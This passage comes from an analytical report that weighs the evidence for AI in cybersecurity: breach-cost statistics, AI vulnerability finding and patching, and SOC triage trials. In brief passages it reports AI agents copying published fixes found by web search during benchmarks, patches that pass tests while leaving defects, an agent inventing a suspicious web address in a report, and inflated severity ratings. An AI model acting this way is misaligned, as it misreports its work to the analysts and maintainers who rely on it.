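The trend over several editions is also evidence against speed being the main reason for the saving. In the IBM video, which appears to describe the 2023 edition, extensive users of AI resolved breaches 108 days sooner and paid about $1.76 million less. The time difference has since fallen to 80 days and then 65, while the cost difference has grown slightly. If faster work produced most of the saving, the saving should have shrunk too.

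The Forum also writes in the white paper that 88% of security teams "report time saving and greater opportunity for proactive defence", and lists this among AI's "measurable" benefits. The figure comes from a 2025 survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products. It includes every team that reported a benefit, however small. This is reasonable evidence that many teams like their tools, but it doesn't show how many hours a buyer can expect to save, or whether the teams used that time to find intruders sooner.

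### Breaches that never happened

All of IBM's figures describe organisations that suffered a breach, so they leave out any attacks that AI stopped completely. This could make AI look less useful than it is.

Suppose ten firms without AI suffer five small breaches at $2 million each and five large ones at $6 million each. Their total loss is $40 million, an average of $4 million per breach. Ten similar firms buy an AI tool that stops all the small breaches and none of the large ones. They lose $30 million in total, but their average cost per breach is $6 million. A study like IBM's would show AI users paying $2 million more per breach, although the tool had saved them $10 million.

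The average cost per breach is also a poor basis for a budget. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) recommends the saving of nearly $2 million as "a concrete figure to put against the cost of the tooling and staffing". But a firm only makes that saving if it has a breach. If the chance of a breach in a given year is 5% (again an invented number) and the saving of $1.93 million per breach is real, it would be worth about $97,000 a year, before subtracting the cost of software and staff. This leaves out any breaches prevented, so the real value could be higher.

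### What would settle the question

IBM and Ponemon could start with the interviews they already have, which show which organisations were short of skilled staff and which used AI extensively. They could publish the average breach cost for each combination. If AI users with enough staff still had much lower costs than non-users with enough staff, staffing would not be a good explanation for the gap. They could do the same for company size, industry and security budget, where they have the data. This would not rule out every confounder, but it would take little work, and if the gap disappeared, that would suggest that one of these factors explains it rather than AI.

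A randomised trial would give much stronger evidence. An insurer or a company that runs security for thousands of clients could randomly choose which clients get an AI tool this year and which get it next year. Well-run firms would then be about equally common in both groups. The researchers would need to use invoices and accounts to add up every firm's total losses and the price of the tool, including for firms that had no breach.

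A trial would be difficult because serious breaches are rare and their costs vary enormously. If 5% of firms had one each year, a trial with 1,000 firms in each group would produce only about 50 breaches per group, and a few very expensive ones could hide the effect of AI. The trial would probably need several thousand firms, or several years, by which time the tools would have changed.

Response speed is much easier to test. Researchers could again assign the tool to firms at random, run the same simulated break-ins at firms with and without it, and measure how long each security team took to notice and contain them. A few dozen firms might be enough, since every firm would face an attack. The test would show whether AI shortens the response to an intrusion and by how much, but not how much money that saves.

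## Judging AI that finds and fixes software weaknesses

IBM's breach figures combine every kind of security AI, but the white paper's case studies are more specific. Several describe using AI to find vulnerabilities before attackers do and remove them. Readers can check this use of AI against evidence from outside the paper, because AI companies and the maintainers of open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) published many results in 2026.

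### Four questions to ask of a case study

The organisations in the white paper chose which projects to submit, what to measure and what to compare it with. Their cases can still show that a tool runs, and at what scale. To judge how much the tool helps, a reader can ask what the organisation compared it with, who measured the result, over how long, and how often the tool was wrong.

The best comparison is with a similar team doing the same work over the same months without the tool. None of the 20 cases includes one. Repsol, a Spanish energy company, says AI agents cut the time it needed to write detection rules and move them to a new monitoring platform by 15%. But people usually get faster during a long migration as they learn the new platform, so some of that gain might have come without AI.

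The case from Check Point, a security company, leaves the other three questions largely open. Check Point says "internal measurements" show that an investigation now takes about an hour, down from roughly three weeks. It doesn't say how many investigations it timed or over what period, so the hour could be typical or unusually fast. It also gives no figure for how often the faster investigations reach a wrong conclusion.

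A tool that looks for vulnerabilities can report a flaw that isn't there, which wastes the time of whoever checks it, or it can miss a real one. Missed flaws are harder to notice and probably more dangerous, because the organisation may believe it is safe.

### From a list of systems to a tested patch

The work starts with mapping, which means listing the systems and software an organisation runs. AI can crawl a company's websites or sort its software into categories. If it overlooks an old server, none of the later steps will cover that server, and the final report will look clean. The list can be long even for one product. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports more than 2,300 outside components in the Chrome browser and related projects, about 1,700 of which reach users.

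The next step is to search for flaws. Fuzzing, an older automated method, runs a program on huge amounts of odd or damaged input and records what makes it crash. An LLM can look for mistakes by reading the code, and it can also set up the fuzzing. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security research firm Trail of Bits, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber built a full set of fuzzing tools for one heavily reviewed code library in under a day. The firm estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks.

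LLMs can find different flaws each time they search, so the Chrome team runs them over the same code repeatedly. The team still uses fuzzing, which it considers especially good at finding bugs that involve distant parts of the program.

Somebody then has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, ideally by reproducing it in a test copy of the software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), about its programme with Trail of Bits to help open-source projects, acknowledges that the most advanced models "produce a high volume of false positives". Chrome has automated part of this step with a system that discards spam and duplicates, then runs the demonstration included in the report on the affected versions of the browser. Sorting one report used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes, sometimes longer.

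AI is often poor at ranking flaws by severity. Trail of Bits found that models "default to rating everything as critical" without explicit guidance, and that documents describing a project's real threats helped a lot. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that Anthropic's AI model Claude had found in open-source software. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. A company that followed Claude's ranking would rush to fix many flaws that could wait. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data for ranking vulnerabilities, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own records.

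AI can also write the patch. For Chrome, one agent proposes several fixes, a second criticises them and picks the best, and others write tests. But a patch can pass every available test and still be wrong. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the term "plausible" for a patch that passes, and warns that such a patch may leave the defect in place, remove a useful feature or add a new vulnerability.

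Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from PHP, a programming language that many websites use. PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed if one endpoint was a decimal number and the other an empty list. PHP's developers corrected the faulty check on input types. A cruder patch would produce an error whenever the faulty code received an endpoint that wasn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a number together with a digit written as text, as in range(9.9, '0'). The cruder patch rejects that too, which would break a website that relied on this feature.

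To catch such patches, Le and colleagues ran four checks on each AI patch:

1. The software still builds.
2. The known crash does not occur in any of ten runs.
3. The project's older tests still pass.
4. The tests that the human developers wrote for their own fix also pass.

On 112 real bugs, AI could often stop the crash, but few of its patches passed the developers' tests, and newer models did only slightly better. The fourth check is strict because a patch can fail it by handling an unusual input in a different but reasonable way. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which is old by late-2026 standards.

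*Vul4Py* (2026), a test on 100 vulnerabilities in Python software, had more encouraging results. The best agent produced 43 patches that passed both security and functional tests. Human reviewers confirmed 41 of them as correct, so passing both was good evidence that a patch worked. The agent had no acceptable patch for the other 57 vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only four correct patches when it had to answer in one attempt without running the code.

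*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyzed failed repairs to software built around LLMs and found that an average of 72.3% of generated patches passed either the security test or the functional test, but not both.

The last step is human review, and reviewers have too much to read. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, an open-source project that software on phones, cars and servers uses to transfer data. He said in May that the project was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). The reports were also much better than before, so the team couldn't ignore them. A tired reviewer may approve a patch that is only plausible, especially if it comes with a long, confident explanation.

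### Agent Oliver

Accenture uses an AI system, Agent Oliver, to map and search its web systems for weaknesses. The consultancy had hundreds of thousands of internet-facing websites, and checking one by hand for common security problems took about 15 minutes. The first part of Agent Oliver visits each site and flags problems such as missing multifactor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity with more than a password. The second part tests web applications with four agents, which map the application, check its settings, probe it for vulnerabilities and write a report.

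The World Economic Forum reports that Accenture used Agent Oliver on more than 100,000 sites and that the time per site fell to under a minute. For 100,000 sites, that gives:

- By hand: 100,000 × 15 minutes = 25,000 hours
- With Agent Oliver: 100,000 × 1 minute ≈ 1,667 hours, as an upper limit

At 1,800 working hours a year, 25,000 hours is about 14 years of one person's work, compared with less than one. But Accenture almost certainly never worked those hours, because its team was too small to check every site by hand. The main benefit is that Accenture now checks many sites it would otherwise have left unchecked. Those extra checks may be worth more than the hours, but they don't reduce what Accenture was already spending on wages.

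The white paper also reports a "93% reduction in manual effort", which seems to be the drop from 15 minutes to one (14 ÷ 15 = 93%). If the agents work alone, the remaining minute is computer time, and the manual effort is whatever time people spend checking the results. The case study doesn't give that time.

It gives no rate of missed flaws either. Agent Oliver could be fast because it is efficient or because it checks less thoroughly than a person. Accenture could find out by having people recheck 300 randomly chosen sites, which would take 75 hours at the old speed. If they found problems on 30 sites and Agent Oliver had flagged 27 of them, it would have missed 10%.

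### Rubrik's three agents

Rubrik's first agent lists a new product's risks, the second checks the code for fixes, and the third compiles the evidence for release. For each risk, the second agent quotes lines of code to show whether developers have fixed it fully, partly or not at all.

The quoted code is a strength because a human reviewer can check it. But the second agent works from the first agent's list. If the first agent misses a risk, the second may never look for it, and the third could certify the product with complete evidence on every listed risk and none on the missed one. The case study doesn't mention a separate search of the code that would catch such a flaw, or who makes the final decision to release the product.

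Rubrik claims "three times the coverage", 50% less review time and more accurate findings. The World Economic Forum doesn't explain what coverage means. If Rubrik now reviews three times as many products and each review takes half as long, its total review time has risen by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). If the total has halved instead, each hour of review covers six times as much. The claim of better accuracy comes with no number. Rubrik could have measured accuracy by having experts review some of the same products without seeing the agents' findings.

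### Big Sleep and CodeMender

Google's Big Sleep agent searches for unknown vulnerabilities in the company's products and in widely used open-source software, and its CodeMender agent writes patches. According to the white paper, CodeMender had patched more than 100 critical security issues since its launch, some of them in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to the software's maintainers.

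Google DeepMind (2025), which developed CodeMender, had already reported 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months of work on the tool. The later figure may or may not include them. Neither source gives the number of patches that reviewers rejected, so the total shows that CodeMender can fix serious flaws in large programs but not how often it succeeds.

Google has since reported that the Chrome team now runs both agents every 24 hours on changes to the browser's code, which the team says stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May 2026. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Ordinary variation between versions is very unlikely to explain such a jump, so this before-and-after comparison is persuasive even without a control group. But the 1,072 include bugs that outsiders reported,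 and Google doesn't say how many its own AI found or fixed.

In July Google also connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that fuzzing has a false-positive rate close to zero, whereas scanners that rely only on AI agents often have a high one. CodeMender starts from a crash that fuzzing has already produced, so it avoids much of the work of confirming that a bug is real. The service offers automated patches only for memory errors in C or C++ programs.

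Kilian and Ingram call Google engineers' review of each patch a "temporary measure during this beta phase". The white paper had presented human review as the way to ensure CodeMender's patches were reliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* reports that Google also offers the agent to businesses as a managed service. Customers should ask who will review its patches.

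### Found, confirmed and patched in 2026

The largest public record comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then withholding from general release because it feared misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, and its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

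Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard of its scans of open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* is a similar running tally for Patch the Planet. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives a recipient's view, after Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email in November.

| Programme | Found | Judged real | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed (94%) | 629 of the 5,087 reported to maintainers (12%) |
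| Patch the Planet, tally by Trail of Bits | 2,036 reports | No separate figure | 466 (23%) |
| Anthropic's scan of curl, from Stenberg | 45 reports | 5 vulnerabilities (11%) and 36 ordinary bugs (80%) | About 30 of the 41 real problems |

The Patch the Planet tally lists 1,357 reports as "reported + confirmed". These, the 466 merged fixes and the 213 fixes awaiting approval add up to the full 2,036 reports, so the label seems to cover every report without a fix. The 1,357 therefore can't be used to calculate a confirmation rate.

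The rates of 94% and 11% mostly measure different things. Anthropic pays security firms to check whether each flaw is real, and its rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Stenberg's team judged whether each flaw was serious enough to count as a vulnerability, and it had recently raised its standard. Of the 45 reports to curl, 41 (91%) described a real problem of some kind. Three of the other four didn't describe bugs, and following the advice in the fourth would have created the vulnerability it described.

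An earlier scan of curl went worse. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that only one of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities turned out to be real, and Garrity adds that three of the other four were false positives. But curl is an unusually hard test because people have examined its code for decades. Its maintainers confirmed 81 vulnerabilities from all sources in 2026 up to November, compared with 188 published in the project's history up to May. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of an April post by Stenberg, says that nearly every report by then showed signs of AI help. AI-assisted searching clearly finds real vulnerabilities, even in well-maintained software.

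The 94% also covers only a sixth of Anthropic's candidates. The reviewers prioritized those that looked most serious, so the rate may differ for the remaining 31,590. Of the 5,087 findings that maintainers received, 3,225 went to them without an outside check.

Maintainers have patched few of the flaws that Anthropic has reported. By May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity ones, or 14%. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon because most reports were recent. By November the share was 12%, although that figure covers flaws of every severity and new reports had kept arriving. Anthropic may have missed some fixes that maintainers released unannounced. But it acknowledges that people can't check and repair flaws as fast as its models find them, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

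The shortage of people matters more in volunteer projects than in companies that repair their own code. Business customers used another Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Some volunteers are also quick, such as the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, who fixed eight flaws within hours of a private report from Trail of Bits. In the curl scan, some of the AI's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. A finished patch protects users only after they install it, and attackers can study it in the meantime.

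In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was asking the public to trust its numbers without releasing the details. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in a ledger, so outsiders can later check that the record wasn't altered. When Garrity examined the ledger about five months into the project, it showed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The ledger also listed 245 withdrawn findings, which made Garrity doubt the confirmation rate. That inference is weaker, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry also counts as withdrawn if an edit gives it a new fingerprint. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

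### Estimating what AI misses

None of these programmes reports how many flaws its AI missed. Nobody can count them directly, because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains.

A buyer can roughly estimate how many flaws an AI tool missed by comparing two independent searches of the same software. Suppose the tool finds 40 flaws and human testers find 20, including 10 that the tool also found. The tool found half of the testers' flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the software contains about 80 (40 × 20 ÷ 10), and the tool missed about 40. The true total is probably higher, since flaws that are easy for people to find are often easy for AI too.

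Another method is to test the tool on old software whose flaws are now public. This is cheaper, but the tool may look up the answers instead of finding the flaws itself. Le and colleagues saw agents with web access search for a bug's reference number and copy the published fix. They also found that in C and C++ projects, providing instructions for building and testing the software raised the share of AI patches that stopped the known crash by about 20%. A tool may therefore do better in a supplier's demonstration on carefully prepared code than in its first month on a customer's own systems.

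## Judging AI that detects attacks and responds to them

Even an organisation that patches quickly will sometimes let an attacker in, and its security operations centre (SOC) then has to notice. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues describe a break-in at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. In November 2021, an intruder got into a server through a badly configured database and downloaded three files to it two minutes later. The intruder then used the server to scan other computers and try 1,069 logins. The attack set off about 1,100 alerts, nearly all of them for the login attempts and none for the break-in or the download.

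An alert can go through six stages: data collection, detection, triage, investigation, containment and a written report. AI can help at each stage, but how it goes wrong differs from stage to stage.

### Collecting data and detecting attacks

A SOC collects logs, which are records of what computers and their users do, and stores them where analysts can search them. If the SOC doesn't collect the right data, no AI can find an attack later. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues examined from 2018 to 2022.

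Large companies can't collect all the data on their computers. The insurer Allianz has 350,000 computers and leaves most of the data on them. When an alert goes off, Allianz's AI generates hypotheses about the cause and fetches only the data needed to test them. This saves a great deal of storage, but an intruder may delete the evidence before the AI fetches it.

According to the World Economic Forum, collecting everything would mean 10–20 gigabytes per second from each computer, or 15 petabytes a day in total. These figures contradict each other. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so:

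15,000,000 GB ÷ 350,000 computers ≈ 43 GB per computer per day

At 10 gigabytes per second, a computer would produce that much in just over four seconds. Perhaps someone wrote "per second" instead of "per day", but 10–20 gigabytes a day would total only 3.5 to 7 petabytes. Allianz's design makes sense with any of these totals, but nobody seems to have checked the figures before publication.

The simplest detection tools look for known signs of attack, such as a file that matches a known piece of malicious software. Machine learning has long supplemented them by learning what is normal for a user or a computer and flagging anything different, such as an accountant who starts downloading source code at night. But it can also flag harmless behaviour, which is often unusual too, and miss an intruder who is careful to look normal.

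LLMs can also interpret what a message means. The bank Santander trained one in several languages to recognise the psychological tricks in phishing emails, such as false urgency or a claim to authority. This can catch a scam from an address that isn't on any blocklist yet. Santander reports that "phishing detection effectiveness" rose by at least 10%. If that means the share of phishing emails caught, a rise from 80% to 88%, for instance, would cut the number missed from 20 in every 100 to 12. But Santander doesn't report how many legitimate emails its system flags, and a genuine fraud warning from a bank is also urgent and authoritative.

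LLMs are slow compared with older methods. According to *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025), existing LLM approaches take three to five seconds per alert. At four seconds each, a million events would take 46 days to read one at a time. A SOC could run many copies of the model at once, but it is usually cheaper to use simpler tools to pick out the suspicious events first.

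### Why "99% accurate" says little

Accuracy is the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly. Almost all events are harmless, so accuracy mostly measures how well the detector classifies harmless ones. If one event in 10,000 is malicious, a detector that never raises an alert is 99.99% accurate.

An analyst needs to know what share of the alerts are real. That share depends on the base rate *b*, the share *d* of malicious events that the tool detects, and the share *f* of harmless events that set off a false alarm.

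Share of alerts that are real = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a detector examines one million events, of which one in 10,000 is malicious, and is right 99% of the time on both kinds:

- Malicious events: 100 × 0.99 = 99 true alerts
- Harmless events: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, about 1%, are real. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) used the same percentages for a medical test and admitted that the answer surprised him.

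Catching more attacks would hardly help here. If the tool caught all 100 malicious events, it would add one true alert to the 99. If it instead cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, it would raise only about 100 false alarms, and about half of its alerts would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's performance. For a small computer installation with two attempted intrusions a day, even a tool that caught every one could raise a false alarm on at most one harmless record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms were to be real.

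A base rate of one in 10,000 is realistic. Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from the Illinois centre and could link only 0.01% of them to successful attacks. The centre's detection rules had already filtered out most harmless activity before producing these alerts. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched activity that turned out to be innocent. A supplier could therefore describe either 0.01% or more than a quarter of the same alerts as attacks, depending on whether it counts failed ones.

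The proportion also varies between organisations and between stages of the process. The security firm Arctic Wolf found that 71% of the alerts its customers received in the year to April 2025 were false alarms, according to SC Media. The Illinois centre lets researchers connect from all over the world, which makes attacks harder to pick out than on a closed company network.

A detector that helps when critical events are common can be useless when they are rare. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) describes an LLM-based system with 82.8% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 12%, and calls this a good balance. If one event in 10,000 were critical, the system would raise about 120,000 false alarms per million events. If one in ten were critical, up to 48% of its alerts could be real. The system seems to sort events that other software has already flagged, so the second case may be closer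 to how people would use it.

The oil company Aramco says AI lets it anticipate threats "with a 99% accuracy rate". Aramco has more than 50 patented AI security tools, and the World Economic Forum doesn't explain which of them the figure covers, what those tools classified, or how many of the events were attacks. A tool with 99% accuracy could be excellent, or it could produce 99 false alarms for every real alert.

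The Dubai Electronic Security Center claims more than 95% accuracy for RZAM, a browser extension and phone app that blocks malicious websites. The center trained RZAM on more than a million web addresses but doesn't define accuracy either. Suppose RZAM were right 95% of the time on both malicious and harmless pages, and one page in 1,000 were malicious. Someone who opened 100 pages a day would have about five harmless ones blocked daily and meet a malicious one about every ten days. Most people would uninstall it within a week. RZAM therefore probably blocks far fewer than 5% of harmless pages, and the 95% may come from a test with a large share of malicious pages. The number of harmless pages blocked per user per day would be a more useful figure.

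A tool can still be valuable when only 1% of its alerts are real. The Illinois centre received at least 24,000 alerts a day and had nine people in its SOC. If AI with the error rates in the worked example sorted those alerts, it would pass on about 240. Nine people could review that many, although they would still need to find the two or three real ones.

### Triage and investigation

ING, a Dutch bank, uses machine learning to sort alerts about possible data leaks, such as an employee sending a confidential file to an outside address. The system has processed 5 million alerts, and ING reports a 20% increase in "analyst precision". Precision usually means the share of flagged alerts that are real, which is the quantity in the formula above and a better measure than accuracy. But the 20% could be a relative increase or a number of percentage points. If 10% of flagged alerts used to be real,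 the share could now be 12% or 30%. Precision can also rise because a tool throws away doubtful alerts, including some real leaks, and ING gives no figure for missed leaks.

Standard Chartered, another bank, combines machine learning with LLMs to score alerts, remove duplicates and summarise cases. It reports 25–35% less manual triage and a 20–30% improvement in triage time. These ranges are more informative than a single "up to" figure. The system also closes repetitive, low-risk cases by itself, within limits the bank sets. If it closed 30% of cases, and they took as long as the others, manual work would fall by 30% even if analysts worked no faster. The saving is worthwhile only if few of those cases are attacks, and the bank doesn't report how many are.

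Spot checks wouldn't easily show how often the AI closes cases that are real attacks. If one closed case in 10,000 were an attack, a reviewer would have to reopen about 10,000 cases, on average, to find one. A security operations center (SOC) could instead stage harmless imitations of attacks, let the alerts join the queue, and count how many the AI closed. A hundred imitations would give a rough estimate.

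When triage leaves an alert open, an analyst investigates which computer it came from, who uses that computer and what happened before and after. This is often the slowest stage. At the Illinois centre, staff detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average. LLM agents can plan the searches, run them and combine the results. In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, the system wrote log searches that ran without human help for 88% of inputs, though a search that runs may still retrieve the wrong data.

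IBM uses an agent-based system called ATOM to investigate alerts for its security customers. IBM says ATOM handles about 95% of daily investigations, that investigations take 37% less time, and that automation saves more than 850 analyst hours a month. That is the work of five or six full-time employees, or slightly more than it takes to staff one desk around the clock. This seems modest for a worldwide service that has automated 95% of its investigations. Perhaps most of those investigations were short, or analysts still spend a lot of time checking them. IBM also says ATOM identified more than 6,700 high-risk activities in a sample of alerts, but it doesn't give the size of the sample or the number of such activities ATOM missed.

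Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured what agents overlook. They replayed four days of recorded activity that included a staged attack, and gave AI agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. For each alert, the agent had to search the logs and then either close the alert or escalate it to a human. The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent's work, and the agents missed at least 40% of the attack alerts with every one, and 70% with the worst.

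One cause was that agents treated an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless, when it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. When their searches found nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

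The researchers then split the work among several agents. One proposes a verdict, another challenges it without sharing the first agent's chain of reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This design missed only seven of the attack alerts (3.1%). It used the same underlying model as the other designs, so a buyer can't judge a product by the name of its model.

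The test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and, in this sample, no false alarms. Simply escalating every alert from those two rules would have beaten every agent, catching 98% of the attack alerts. Nobody could have known this in advance, and on most networks such errors are often harmless. But it makes the 40% miss rate look worse and the 3.1% less impressive.

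Attacks also made up 18% of alerts in the test, a far higher share than in a typical SOC. About 95% of the alerts that the best design escalated were real. Its false-alarm rate was about 1.1%, so at the Illinois centre's base rate, slightly under 1% of the alerts it escalated would be real.

### Containment and the report

Containing an attack doesn't always need AI. Since 2020 the Illinois centre has used a special router to handle some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the addresses involved. Mistakes do more harm at this stage than in triage, because a false alarm can lock out a customer or shut down a working system.

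The security company Batuta uses AI to turn plain instructions into scripts, short programs that carry them out. Its example is "block port 445", which closes the channel that Windows computers use to share files. That could stop an intruder from spreading through the network, but it could also stop employees from opening shared documents. The tool has built-in checks against harmful actions such as wiping a disk, and it asks for a person's approval before sensitive ones.

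Batuta's figures are harder to accept. It says the tool makes writing scripts up to 12 times faster, and that tasks which took an hour now take under a minute. An hour's work done 12 times faster takes five minutes, and finishing it in under a minute would take a tool more than 60 times faster. Batuta also claims a 99% reduction in manual effort, which would cut an hour of manual work to 36 seconds, and says its teams are up to eight times more productive. Each figure may be true of some task, but they can't all be true of the same one. The productivity claim is probably closest to what a buyer would notice.

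The analyst's last step is to write a report of what happened. LLMs are well suited to this, and analysts already use them for similar work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The most common uses were understanding commands (31%) and writing or editing text (22%). The danger is that an LLM can invent a detail that reads just like a real one. The report is usually AI's last contribution to a case, since the white paper found little use of AI in recovery.

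### How analysts perform with AI

A trial that randomly assigns people to use AI avoids the confounding that weakens the breach-cost figures. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit organisation for security education, ran one with an investigation tool made by Dropzone AI. Its *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives the detailed accuracy results. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails that users report as suspicious. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, had no control group but studied real cases in a university's SOC.

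| Study | People and task | Speed with AI | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 people, two simulated alerts | 45% and 61% faster | Correct conclusions: 97% with AI and 68% without on one alert, 85% and 63% on the other |
| Bono | 167 analysts, 25 emails each | 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | When the AI wrongly called an email safe, 46% of analysts' verdicts were wrong with AI and 17% without |
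| Banstola and colleagues | Six analysts, 108 live cases | 30–50% less time, partly from analysts' own estimates | Analysts kept the AI's verdict in 67% of cases, and nobody independently checked the verdicts |

The first trial is good evidence that AI can help people investigate some alerts faster and better. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release understates the result by saying analysts were 22–29% more accurate, when those figures are percentage points and the relative improvement was 35–43%. But two alerts are a small sample of what a SOC deals with, and the Alliance mentions no case in which the AI gave wrong advice. Dropzone, which sells the tool, supported the project, though the Alliance says the company had no influence over the content.

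The Alliance also concludes that AI makes analysts more resistant to fatigue. Without AI, the completeness of investigations fell by 29% from the first alert to the second. With AI, it fell by 16%. However, the alerts were about different systems, so the second may have been harder to investigate fully. A test of fatigue would also need to last longer than two alerts.

This trial is especially useful because Bono included wrong AI verdicts. Microsoft's agent had classified all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono made some of its verdicts wrong and gave those plausible explanations. One group of analysts saw the verdicts, another unknowingly got the emails in the AI's order of priority, and a control group got them in random order.

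When the AI wrongly called an email malicious, analysts who saw its verdict agreed 54% of the time. The control group made the same mistake unaided 48% of the time, a difference that could be chance. Wrong "not malicious" verdicts had a much larger effect, nearly tripling the share of malicious emails that analysts missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this tendency to rely too much on a machine's output "automation bias". People may overlook signs of an error or believe that the machine's judgement is better than their own. In this trial, Bono had told the analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, so it was reasonable for them to trust those verdicts most of the time.

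Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the AI labels safe, since they mostly agree with the label. Skipping those emails produced around four fifths of the increase in malicious emails found per minute. But analysts who reviewed them caught 54% of the malicious ones the AI had missed, all of which would get through if nobody reviewed them.

How many malicious emails are missed depends on how often the AI is wrong. The figure of 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. With an agent that misses one malicious email in five, Bono estimates that analysts and AI together would catch 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. Adjusting for analysts' experience reduced the difference to four points, which was not statistically significant. Bono takes this as a sign that the productivity gain doesn't reduce protection. But the reported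 significance level implies a margin of error of roughly 11 or 12 points, so the trial can't rule out a serious drop.

In an earlier Microsoft trial of 149 novices, those with an AI assistant worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate than those without. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* gives the trial less weight than peer-reviewed work because Microsoft was evaluating its own product and participants knew whether they had AI. Both objections also apply at least partly to Bono's trial, but they are weaker against its finding on false reassurance because that finding is unfavorable to a company that sells such tools.

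Banstola and colleagues studied a less controlled but more realistic setting. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the SOC for 14 months and helped build an AI agent that gathers evidence and drafts reports. The agent can search the university's systems but can't change anything in them. In the last four months, experienced analysts could use it on cases of their choice.

Analysts used the agent for only three cases in the first four weeks. They wanted to see the evidence for themselves, and one insisted on repeating every search. The researchers then made the agent attach screenshots of the pages where it had found its information. This didn't change the agent's analysis, but it made the analysis much quicker to check. In the final four weeks, analysts used the agent for nearly half of all cases.

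The time savings are uncertain because nobody had timed the analysts without AI. The researchers relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long cases used to take. For two of the three main users, the typical case took less time with AI than they had estimated for manual work. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes with AI, and had estimated that manual work took 8 minutes for a routine case and 20 to 30 for a complex one. That analyst reported saving 10 minutes per case but may not have saved any time.

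In one report, the agent invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst found out only by asking where it had come from. More often, the agent lacked local knowledge. It reached no firm conclusion on 15 alerts for a type of connection that can hide an attack. The analysts closed these alerts as harmless because students at the university often set up such connections.

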